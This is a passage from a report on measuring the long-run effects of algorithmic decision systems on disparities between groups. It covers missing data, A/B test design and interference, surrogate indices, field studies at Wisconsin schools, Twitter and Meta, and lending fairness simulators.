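A 2019 paper described this problem and called prognostic models "victims of their own success". Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it might help explain the results of studies such as a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis warning system, though a model can also score badly because it doesn't suit a new hospital's patients. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether a model scored badly because its warnings were useful or because its predictions were poor.

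The records become more informative if the hospital knows whom it treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two types of patient, where the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
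| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the last row and the hospital warnings in the first. The table applies only if the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else affecting their outcomes changes. It doesn't cover the case where a hospital already treated some patients and not others before it had a model, as most did.

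### People who leave no trace

With selective labels, the records lack outcomes for some people but still include their names and applications. People who stop using a system, or never approach it, may not appear in its data at all, and their absence can make a disparity seem to shrink.

Suppose a voice assistant misunderstands 5% of requests from native speakers. Among 1,000 non-native speakers, it misunderstands 5% of requests from the 600 with light accents and 30% from the 400 with strong ones, for an average of 15%. If 360 of those 400 stop using the assistant, the average for the remaining non-native speakers falls to 6.6%. The recorded gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.6, although the assistant hasn't improved for anybody.

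Applicants can disappear in the same way. Suppose an employer hires 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.67, well below the four-fifths line. The next year, 400 people in the second group decide that applying is a waste of time. The employer hires 180 of the 600 who still apply. That is 30%, the same rate as for the first group, so the ratio rises to 1 even though the employer hired 20 fewer people from the second group than the year before.

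An employer that tracks the number of applicants could notice a fall, but its records wouldn't show the reason. The missing people might have given up, found better jobs or moved away. To find out, someone would have to contact them or compare the applicants with a list of potential candidates from another source.

### Jobs that never existed

A hire that an employer never makes leaves even less evidence, because there may be no vacancy and no applicants. Researchers can estimate the number of missing hires only by assuming how many hires employers would otherwise have made. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US attempted such an estimate for American office work in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. RAISE US, which helps workers adjust to AI, launched in June 2026 with AI companies among its backers, according to the Rockefeller Foundation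 (2026).

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would imply. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its path from 2005 to 2019. The report describes the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place".

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for only about half of the shortfall. The other 800,000 are the difference between the April 2023 level and the trend line's current level, so they depend entirely on the line. The line projects past growth forward for about seven years. If growth would have slowed by a third of a percentage point a year anyway, perhaps because the labour force was expanding more slowly, the shortfall would be half as large. If it would have slowed by two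 thirds of a point, there would be no shortfall. A line based only on the years of recovery after the 2008 financial crisis would probably be steeper and imply more missing jobs.

A different baseline can reverse the conclusion. An earlier article from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, compared employment with its level before the pandemic rather than with its trend. Many of the industries concerned employed more people than before the pandemic, so the article concluded that white-collar jobs weren't disappearing.

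Even a correct trend line would not identify the cause of a shortfall, so the report offers AI only as a possible explanation. According to Irwin and Brown, it cautions that higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic may also have contributed. The timing also gives some reason to doubt AI's role. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) says the decline in office jobs began long before advances in AI threatened wider job losses. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the decline from late 2022 and attributes it to a mixture of earlier over-hiring, streamlining and automation. The same sectors continued to increase their output as they cut jobs, which would happen if software replaced staff, but also if companies let go of people they had never needed.

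Comparing industries gives better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. This comparison rules out causes that affect every industry equally, but not a pandemic hiring boom that was larger in the industries that later adopted AI.

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, people starting their careers bear most of the loss, while existing staff keep their jobs. An audit of hiring decisions would miss this disparity because it compares applicants for the vacancies that remain. No one can identify the people who would have filled the missing posts, so any estimate of how the loss divides between groups also requires an assumption about whom employers would have hired.

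### What records can still reveal

Records can set limits, which statisticians call bounds, on what is missing. In the lending example, the lender refused 500 people in each group, and anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. Its error rate for either group is therefore between 5% and 55%. That range requires no assumptions, but it is too wide to show which group the lender misjudges more often.

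Differences between decision-makers can narrow the uncertainty about refused applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a 2017 proposal by Lakkaraju and colleagues to use the records of lenient decision-makers to estimate how often a new model would fail. Suppose the lender's figures come from a strict loan officer, and the lender assigns applications more or less at random, so every officer sees a similar mix of people. A more lenient colleague approves 800 of every 1,000 applicants in group B, and 640 of them repay. At least about 640 of the strict officer's 1,000 applicants in that group would then have repaid too. The strict officer approved only 450 good borrowers, and so must have refused at least 190. The 200 people the lenient officer refused might all have repaid as well, so the maximum is 390.

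The table shows the results of the same reasoning for both groups, assuming the lenient officers' loans to group A fit the earlier figures. The strict officer's true error rates are 15% and 30%.

| Most lenient officer approves | Possible error rate for group A | Possible error rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no one more lenient) | 5% to 55% | 5% to 55% |
| 80% | 13% to 33% | 24% to 44% |
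| 90% | 14.5% to 24.5% | 28% to 38% |

With an officer who approves 90%, the ranges no longer overlap, so the bank can show that the strict officer makes more mistakes about group B without approving anyone new. The comparison fails if officers choose their own cases, or if they offer different terms that affect repayment. It also depends on officers differing in how strict they are, so a bank that replaces them with a single model and a single cut-off can no longer make it.

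The same variation can reveal some long-run effects if the bank can follow refused applicants through a credit bureau. Suppose the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus another 30 of every 100 applicants. Five years later, the people assigned to the lenient officer, whether or not they got a loan, have credit scores averaging 6 points higher than those assigned to the strict one. The extra loans therefore raised their recipients' scores by about 20 points on average. That figure applies only to applicants the two officers would decide differently, and it excludes effects on anyone else, such as neighbours who apply after seeing a friend succeed.

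Leniency comparisons cannot show whether applicants whom every officer refuses would repay a loan, or whether a treatment would help a kind of patient to whom a hospital has stopped giving it. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some of those applicants, and the hospital would have to give some of those patients the treatment. A hospital could also compare patients' outcomes before and after it introduced a model, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may have changed at the same time. They recommend a randomised trial that gives only some clinicians access to the model and measures success by patients' outcomes, not the model's accuracy.

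## Experiments and field studies over long periods

In a randomised trial, chance alone determines who gets the new system, which provides a comparison that an organisation's own records lack. Technology companies call these trials A/B tests, and some of the largest run more than ten thousand a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Such a test can easily miss an effect that builds up over years, most simply because the early effect is too small to detect.

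### How large a test has to be

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. For two groups with rates near 50%, this takes about

n = 3.92 / d²

people per group, where d is the gap as a fraction, so 0.02 for 2 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9,800 people per group, and detecting a 0.1-point gap takes about 3.9 million.

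If each round multiplies a gap by 1.05, a gap of 0.1 points passes 2 points after 62 rounds. Suppose a company retrains a recommender every night and tests it for two weeks. By the end of the test, the gap is 0.2 points, and the company would need nearly a million people per group to detect it. After 62 nights, it would need 9,800 per group.

These figures are for a gap under one system. To test whether a new model widens the gap, the company has to compare the gap between two groups under the new model with the gap under the old one, which takes twice as many people in each of the four sets. If the gap starts at 5 points, stays there under the old model and grows by 5% a round under the new one, the two models' gaps differ by 0.25 points after one round. Detecting that difference takes about 1.3 million people in each set. After ten rounds the difference is 3.1 points, and about 7,900 people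 in each set are enough.

When a gap reinforces itself, a longer test can replace a much larger one. But this works only if each model's feedback loop runs separately during the test, and companies usually let the loops mix.

### When the comparison group is affected too

Interference occurs when a treatment given to one person affects other people, including those in the comparison group. Markets are one cause. In the earlier example, 1,000 people compete for 100 interviews. If a trial gave the favoured writing tool to a random half of them, 12% of the users and 8% of the others would get an interview. This benefit of 4 percentage points would vanish if everyone had the tool, because there would still be only 100 interviews.

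Social contact has a similar effect. Someone whose news feed has no ranking algorithm still reads what friends pass on from feeds that do.

Retraining on shared data can let each half of a test affect the other, even if the people in them never meet or compete. Suppose a gap starts at 1 point. An old algorithm reproduces whatever gap is in its training data, while a new one enlarges it by 5%. Each serves half the users, and every night the company retrains both on everyone's data. After fifty rounds, the gap is about 3.5 points under the new algorithm and 3.4 under the old, a difference of less than 0.2. On separate populations, it would have been about 11.5 points under the new algorithm and still 1 under the old. Sharing the data therefore hides nearly all of the new algorithm's damage and makes the old one look worse than it is.

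The Los Angeles policing trial had this weakness because the algorithm and the analysts drew on the same growing crime records. Separate training sets don't fully solve the problem. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that algorithms can also influence each other through shared features. For example, both might use a count of an item's past clicks, which includes clicks the other produced.

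Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, use the term "symbiosis bias" for the effect of shared training data. They argue that a test should include the feedback loop within each algorithm but block the loops between algorithms. In their simulation, two recommenders competed while 100 users chose among up to 1,000 items. The worst ordinary tests overstated by nearly ten times how often people would take up an algorithm's recommendations. Often one algorithm benefited from the other's exploration, which it would have had to do itself if it had served everyone.

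Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a real test on a recommender with millions of users. The test assigned whole countries to an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, viewing of recent content rose more in those where people usually watched the same things as people in the treated countries. This is what would happen if the shared system had learned which new items to recommend from the treated countries' data. They caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, since similar countries might have changed together for other reasons.

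### Keeping the two halves apart

Switching everyone to a new algorithm directly affects what people see and has a further effect through the data the algorithm then learns from. Brennan and colleagues' equations show how much of the data effect each type of test captures when half the users get each algorithm. The first row of the table assumes that data from either algorithm is equally useful to both.

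| Design | Data effect captured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both algorithms learn from everyone | None | Misses the loop |
| Each learns only from its own users | Half | Less training data for both algorithms |
| Whole communities get one algorithm | All except what the algorithms learn across communities | Less precise results |

Separating the data captures only half the effect because each algorithm learns from half as many people as it would after a full launch. Having less data can also distort the comparison if one algorithm needs more data than the other. A company can at least make the two sets equal in size by leaving its remaining users out of the comparison. A stricter version divides the items as well as the users, so that users in one half cannot see items from the other. This version did best in the simulation's main comparison, but it leaves each algorithm with half as many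 items to recommend.

Randomising communities avoids these losses, but people in the same place tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If the correlation between two people in the same town is 0.01, a trial that randomises towns of 1,000 needs about eleven times as many people as one that randomises individuals. It would need about 108 towns in each group to detect a 2-percentage-point difference in a rate. Many services don't have that many separate communities, and people in different towns may still influence each other through a shared model.

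Another option is to switch the entire population back and forth between algorithms. Brennan and colleagues note that the effects of one period can carry over into the next. This test would be a poor way to measure a loop that takes years to build up, because the carry-over is the effect that matters.

Researchers have also looked for ways to share some of the data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) estimates how likely each record is to have come from one algorithm or the other, and weights it accordingly in training. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter for advertising auctions, where a model chooses an advertisement and a bid, and gets a record only if the bid wins. The model under test keeps a record from its rival only if it would have ranked the same advertisement highly and would not have bid much less. In a live test,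 filtering brought results such as click rates closer to those of a reference model free of interference than sharing all or none of the data did, though the best settings varied.

A study of disparities would also need to check whether the filter removes mostly one group's records. This happens if two models disagree mostly about that group, and the model under test may then learn less about the people whose treatment is being studied.

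### Predicting the long run from early results

Even a well-separated test can end too soon. A common response is to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction:

1. In a randomised trial, the researchers record early measurements for people with and without the treatment.
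2. In a separate dataset that covers many years, they fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the same early measurements.
3. They use that model to predict the long-run outcome for everyone in the trial, and compare the average prediction for the two halves.

For example, suppose a new lending policy raises credit scores by 10 points after six months. In older records, each extra point at six months goes with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance of getting a mortgage within five years. The policy's estimated effect on that chance is an increase of 3 percentage points. With several early measurements, the researchers multiply the policy's effect on each measurement by that measurement's coefficient and add the results.

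The method depends on three assumptions. First, assignment in the trial must be random, or as good as random once the researchers account for people's characteristics. Second, the early measurements must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that two similar people with the same early results have the same prospects whether or not they got the treatment (surrogacy). Third, early results must predict later ones in the same way in both datasets (comparability). The two datasets can't be used to test surrogacy, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

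Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. The trial in Riverside followed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group for nine years. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. The researchers set the long-run results aside and tried to estimate this effect from the early ones, using records on 13,725 people in three other places.

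| Early results used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 quarters | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 quarters | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the average effect so far was almost twice that result. The programme pushed people to take any available job, and its effect faded over the years. The index accounted for this because the older records showed how much early employment usually mattered later.

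The six-quarter estimate was accurate partly by luck, because when Athey and colleagues tested their assumptions on the full data, comparability failed. They calculated that without assuming surrogacy, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without assuming comparability, anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked in earlier trials, which would give later researchers some reason to trust a particular set of early measurements.

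### Where feedback defeats the index

Unlike the job-training programme, which gave people help and then ended, a deployed algorithm keeps making decisions, and retraining changes those decisions. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the usual surrogacy assumption because it continues to affect people after the early measurements.

Suppose a lender tests a model that retrains every month, and credit scores after six months are the same as under the old model. Over the next five years, the new model gradually stops approving some members of one group, and their group's average score falls by 20 points. An index based on the six-month scores predicts no effect. Athey and colleagues' formula for the error is

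missed effect = average of d(s) × ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s)) / [ρ(1 − ρ)]

where d(s) is the long-run effect of the treatment that remains among people with the same early result s, ρ(s) is the share of those people who got the treatment, and ρ is the share in the whole trial. If the early results are the same in both halves, ρ(s) equals ρ and the fraction equals 1. The index then misses the full 20 points.

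Comparability also fails in this example, because the lender's older records show how early scores led to later ones under the old model, when people with a given score faced different decisions. The lender might do better by adding an early measurement closer to the feedback loop, such as the number of repayment records it collects from each group. It would still need older data from a similar loop to know what a fall in that number leads to.

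An index can also fail when something unmeasured influences both early and late results. People with more free time may click more this week and stay with a service longer, which makes clicks look more valuable than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could then raise early engagement but lower long-term retention, a reversal called the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method for handling such hidden causes.

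### How often early results mislead

Companies find that early results usually point in the right direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared an index's predictions from early data with two-month results at Netflix, and the two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant. But a rule that always predicted no significant effect would have been right about 79% of the time, and the index identified only 65% of the changes that had a significant positive effect at two months. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index using the first month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

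Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that effects rarely reverse over time, but some known reversals took a long time to appear. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer rules against low-quality content. After a month, this group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. In a YouTube test that demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

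Effects can also grow or shrink without changing direction. In a test of advertising on the music service Pandora, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. At Pinterest, the effect of a notification badge on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

These tests measured engagement or revenue for users as a whole, so they can't show how often a gap between groups reverses or grows. Short tests also include too many active users and may miss people who don't visit during the test. If a service has already driven away many members of one group, a new test may measure effects only on those who stayed.

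### A decade of dropout predictions in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which schoolchildren would not graduate from high school on time. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White students in the state graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students who had received a score from the system in eighth grade and whose results were known.

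The system ranked students fairly well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk. The researchers tested whether a high-risk label helped students by comparing those whose scores were just above the cut-off with those just below it. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6.

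That estimate rests on only 1,888 students, because few of the 215,000 were close enough to the cut-off. It is so uncertain that the label's true effect would have had to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The state also let schools decide how to act on the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help students received. If the label had no effect, researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the help didn't work or students never received it.

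The scores treated groups unequally. Among students who in fact graduated 80% of the time, White students had a predicted chance of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. Both figures were low enough for a high-risk label, but a school that worked down the ranking would have reached the White students first. Near the cut-off, the same error would have given some White students the label while equally at-risk non-White students went without it. (Help given to high-risk students could make the predictions look too pessimistic, but an effect of around 5 points is far too small to explain errors of this size.)

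If the label led to useful help, this ranking could have widened the graduation gap. But districts with more Black and Hispanic students used the system more, which could have narrowed it. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the system made existing inequalities worse.

Although its data span most of a decade, the study also provides little evidence about retraining. Each year the state fitted a new model to the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. The 2020–21 model, for example, was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If earlier models had the same lag, every student in the study got a score from a model trained on cohorts that had finished eighth grade before the first available scores, in 2013–14. The data would then contain no complete round of feedback through retraining.

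### Twitter's comparison group

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. It measured how many people in each group saw posts by politicians from seven countries between April and August 2020, and adjusted for the sizes of the groups.

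In six of the countries, ranking increased the main right-wing party's reach more than its left-wing rival's. In Canada, the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, so ranking raised the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by about 87%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%, a relative advantage of about 30%. The difference in Germany was not significant. Huszár and colleagues call the extra reach amplification. Their figures cover a single period and don't show whether feedback made the difference grow.

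Individual politicians' gains were not significantly linked to their party. Both results can be true because a party's total reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap.

Members of the comparison group saw posts that users of the ranked feed had chosen to share, which probably reduced the measured differences. Politicians may also have learned to write the kind of post that the algorithm ranks highly. Users of both feeds would then see those posts, so comparing the feeds couldn't reveal the change. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the 2020 algorithm was partly a product of the experiment.

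### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta staff changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 American election. One experiment replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that this increased political and untrustworthy content, as well as content from moderate friends and sources with ideologically mixed audiences, but reduced uncivil content. One of the researchers told Stars and Stripes (2023) that the experiments had a big effect on what people saw but very little on their political attitudes.

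The dispute concerns the ranked feed, which served as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to this feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the original paper didn't report them. The original paper found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

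A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. The election fell 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, affected only the ranked feed and lasted until the experiment ended, then without them the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies measure untrustworthiness differently, and that a surge of election misinformation could complicate their estimate.

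Outsiders can't do much better than this because Meta hasn't published the full list of changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. On 30 November, Meta stopped demoting posts with certain voter-fraud keywords, and it started again after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, so at least one measure ended partway through the experiment. The original researchers stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested.

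Even with a stable comparison, the experiment could not have shown how Facebook affects politics over many years. People with the chronological feed still had friends with ranked feeds, and they read news outlets that had spent years adapting to Facebook's algorithm. Three months without ranking might have little effect on someone's opinions even if a decade with it had changed them.

### Whether the gaps grew

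None of these three field studies shows whether a gap between groups grew, held steady or shrank from year to year. The Wisconsin researchers combined several cohorts, the Twitter figures cover less than five months, and Meta's experiments lasted three months.

None of the more recent field studies discussed here, from 2025 and 2026, tracked a disparity for a year or more, so they provide no count of how many gaps grew, held steady or shrank. The Netflix recommender trial of 2025 lasted 60 days. The pymetrics hiring study, published in 2026, covers four years of applications, but its main figures on adverse impact are totals for the whole period. The long company tests that Sigerson and colleagues list, including a 21-month Pandora experiment published in 2025, tracked users or revenue overall. Other researchers may have tracked a disparity for that long, and companies may have unpublished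 results. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce even on how ordinary effects change over time, partly because long experiments are expensive.

Some of the necessary data already exist. Wisconsin could compare the errors in White and non-White students' scores for each cohort, including cohorts scored after 2018, when the models could first have been trained on data from students who had received scores themselves. Twitter ran the same two kinds of feed from 2016, so it could have measured the difference in reach between parties every year to see whether it widened.

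## Simulating years of deployment

A simulator can run hundreds of thousands of rounds of decisions in about an hour, far more than any field study could follow. It replaces a lender's customers with an artificial population and repeats a loop like this:

```
create a population: groups, wealth, credit scores, chances of repaying
for each round:
    some people apply
    the lender's rule approves or refuses each applicant
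    approved applicants repay or default
    update wealth, scores and willingness to apply
    add the new repayment records to the lender's data
    retrain the rule, if retraining is due
    record the gap between groups
run it all again with new random draws, then with other assumptions
```

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same starting population under two different lending rules and compare the outcomes, which a real lender can't do. The simulator also includes a repayment probability for every refused applicant. But its designers have to choose those probabilities and the equations for how each decision changes people, and the size of the feedback depends largely on those equations.

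### Three tools for lending

Google released an early general-purpose tool, ML-fairness-gym, in February 2020, alongside a paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes how the tool works. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tries many possible environments, and *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which past decisions affect who applies.

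| | ML-fairness-gym | FairSense | Eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A decision rule and one environment | Design options, a range of environments and a fairness measure | A learning algorithm and a goal combining profit and fairness |
| How borrowers change | Repayment raises the credit score, default lowers it | The same, with score changes of several sizes | Repayment raises wealth, default changes nothing |
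| Outputs | Scores, loans and error rates over time | A ranking of what affects the gap most | Wealth, loans and profit over time |
| Main lending result | Equal opportunity widened the score gap but brought the poorer-scoring group more loans | The approval gap grew less under a profit-seeking lender | Penalising the wealth gap kept it small, while equal opportunity let it grow |

ML-fairness-gym extended the one-step lending model to many rounds. Srinivasan reports that a lender following equal opportunity sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking lender would. More of that group's borrowers defaulted, so its average score fell further behind. Whether the policy hurt the group depends on whether one measures credit scores or access to loans.

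The tool also showed that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good applicants from both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. If group A has 100 good applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100, the lender approves 80% of A's good applicants over the two years but only 60% of B's.

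Besides lending, the tool covers college admissions, site inspections for incidents and vaccine allocation, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). According to the tool's documentation, these environments are toy examples, and good performance in one is not enough to certify a system for real use.

### Searching many possible environments

Because it is uncertain how people will respond to a system, FairSense simulates many possibilities. A developer lists options for the system, such as the type of model, and plausible values for the environment, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. FairSense simulates each combination repeatedly with different random draws. It then runs a sensitivity analysis, using regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-run unfairness each factor explains.

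She and colleagues applied it to three systems:

- **Lending** (768 combinations). The gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants widened by 3.2 percentage points on average. Whether the lender sought profit alone or followed equal opportunity explained 77% of the variation.
- **Opioid risk scores** (168 combinations). Doctors use these scores to decide whether a patient can safely have opioid painkillers. The gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.3% to 2.9%, and the type of prediction model explained 97% of the variation.
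- **Predictive policing** (105 combinations). A measure of how unevenly districts received patrols rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation, and a higher share made patrols more even.

A developer could use such a ranking to decide what to measure first, but a factor can explain most of the variation and still have a small effect. In the lending case, the regression implies that the approval gap widened only about 2.5 points less under the profit-seeking lender.

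The measure behind that comparison also favours systems that start out unequal, because it subtracts the initial gap from the largest later one. An approval gap that stays at 30 points scores zero, while one that grows from 5 points to 12 scores 7. The profit-seeking lender therefore scored better because its gap grew less, which doesn't show that it treated the groups more equally.

The ranking also depends on the ranges the developer chooses. The discovery rate outside hotspots ranged from 20% to 50%, but the rate inside them ranged only from 80% to 100%. Based on the regression's figures, an equally wide range inside the hotspots would have raised that factor's contribution from 5% of the variation to 9%. In every lending run, a default lowered the borrower's score by between 16 and 40 points, so the search could not show what would happen if defaults were harmless or ruinous.

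The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the fairness measure. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared how quickly fairness changed under several algorithms in the Baltimore policing simulation. An algorithm that estimates risk from a long history of crimes had the slowest change in neighbourhood fairness in 75% of scenarios, but the slowest change on one measure of racial fairness in only 37.5%.

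### When approvals affect who applies

Eutopia has a population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, built from American census records. Men start with $13,200 more wealth on average. Each group applies for loans more often after its members are approved, and as it becomes richer relative to the other group. The lender trains for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds each, then lends for 3,000 more while continuing to learn.

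Palit and colleagues compared lenders with different goals. "Equal outcomes" here means the version that penalises any difference in average wealth between men and women. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Goal | Share of maximum profit | Final wealth gap | Men never given a loan | Women never given a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 100% | $1,181,000 | not reported | not reported |
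| Equal opportunity | 99% | $1,087,000 | 24% | 21% |
| Equal outcomes, fixed penalty | 65% | $46,500 | 1% | 1% |
| Equal outcomes, adjustable penalty | 17% | $72,000 | 0% | 0% |

The lender with the fixed penalty produced the much-quoted result of a closed gap and two-thirds of the maximum profit. When the algorithm adjusted the penalty itself, it raised the penalty to the limit for about half of the episodes, and the lender approved three-quarters of applications and made little on each loan.

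The gap grew in dollars, from $13,200 to $46,500, but shrank as a share of average wealth, which rose by roughly $750,000. Averaging across runs also understates the gaps within them, because runs that end with men ahead offset runs that end with women ahead. With the adjustable penalty, the average gap within a run was $252,000, more than three times the figure in the table.

Equal opportunity failed because the lender could satisfy it early and then concentrate on profit. The lender approved 65% of applications from each group, but men eventually filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so men received about four times as many loans. Two other versions of equal opportunity reward high approval rates for good borrowers instead of penalising differences. Across all three versions, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan.

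When the goal rewarded total wealth, women overtook men and ended up about $2 million ahead. When it rewarded the wealth of whichever group was poorer, they ended up about $3 million ahead. Only the penalty on the gap counteracted a lead by either group.

### What those figures assume

No loan in Eutopia can make a borrower poorer, because a repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth and a default costs the borrower nothing. Suppose a default instead cost the borrower the full value of the loan. Someone with the average default risk of 15% would, on average, gain 14.5% of the loan's value from repayment and lose 15% from default, a slight net loss. The riskiest people, who default a quarter of the time, would lose an average of about 12% of the loan's value each time they borrowed. A policy of lending to almost everyone would then do harm, and some of the people who never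 got a loan might be better off without one.

This also changes how to interpret Eutopia's agreement with earlier work. Palit and colleagues say that their equal-opportunity lender reproduces the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues (2018) described. But the harm in the earlier model comes from lending too much to people who then default, while in Eutopia, where defaults are harmless, it comes from women applying and borrowing less. A regulator would need to know which was happening, since extra lending would worsen the harm from defaults but reduce the harm from borrowing too little.

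Two assumptions about risk matter as well:

- Men and women have the same spread of default risks, so a lender can approve both groups at the same rate without taking on more bad loans from either. Keeping two-thirds of the profit would probably be harder if the groups' risks differed.
- A person's risk never changes. The lender breaks even at a default risk of 15.3%, so about half of each group stays unprofitable however rich its members become. If risk fell as borrowers grew wealthier, a profit-seeking lender would have more reason to give them a first loan.

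The equation for applications may matter most. A group whose wealth is 10% above the overall average applies about 20% more often than it would at the average. If the lender approves everyone, the richer group's wealth grows by a larger percentage than the poorer group's, so its relative lead widens. If a 10% lead in wealth raised applications by only 5%, the relative lead would shrink under the same lender.

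When the lender approved everyone in Eutopia, men's wealth grew 10.2 times as fast as women's. Solving the application equation by hand, including its minimum application rate, gives a long-run ratio of about 10.6. The tenfold difference therefore follows mostly from the chosen settings. It shows what equal treatment could do if people applied this way, but Palit and colleagues had no data on whether they do.

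They did test other settings with the adjustable penalty. Doubling both the effect of an approval on later applications and the wealth gained from a repaid loan raised the final gap from $252,000 to $1.2 million, although the runs varied so much that the size of the increase is uncertain. Halving both reduced the gap to $96,000. They did not report tests of the link between relative wealth and applications, or of the fixed penalty that produced the two-thirds figure.

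The successful lender had another advantage in its algorithm, performative policy gradient, which works out how each decision will change the population by running a simplified copy of Eutopia's own equations. A real lender would have to estimate those equations first. An ordinary learning algorithm that treated the population as fixed did much worse, and under five of the six fairness goals it ended up approving nearly everyone.

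People might also respond in ways that Eutopia leaves out. In that simulation, a refusal has no direct effect on later applications. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates applicants who leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. When the lender followed no fairness rule, its decisions appeared to become fairer because disadvantaged applicants had left.

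### Checking a simulator against history

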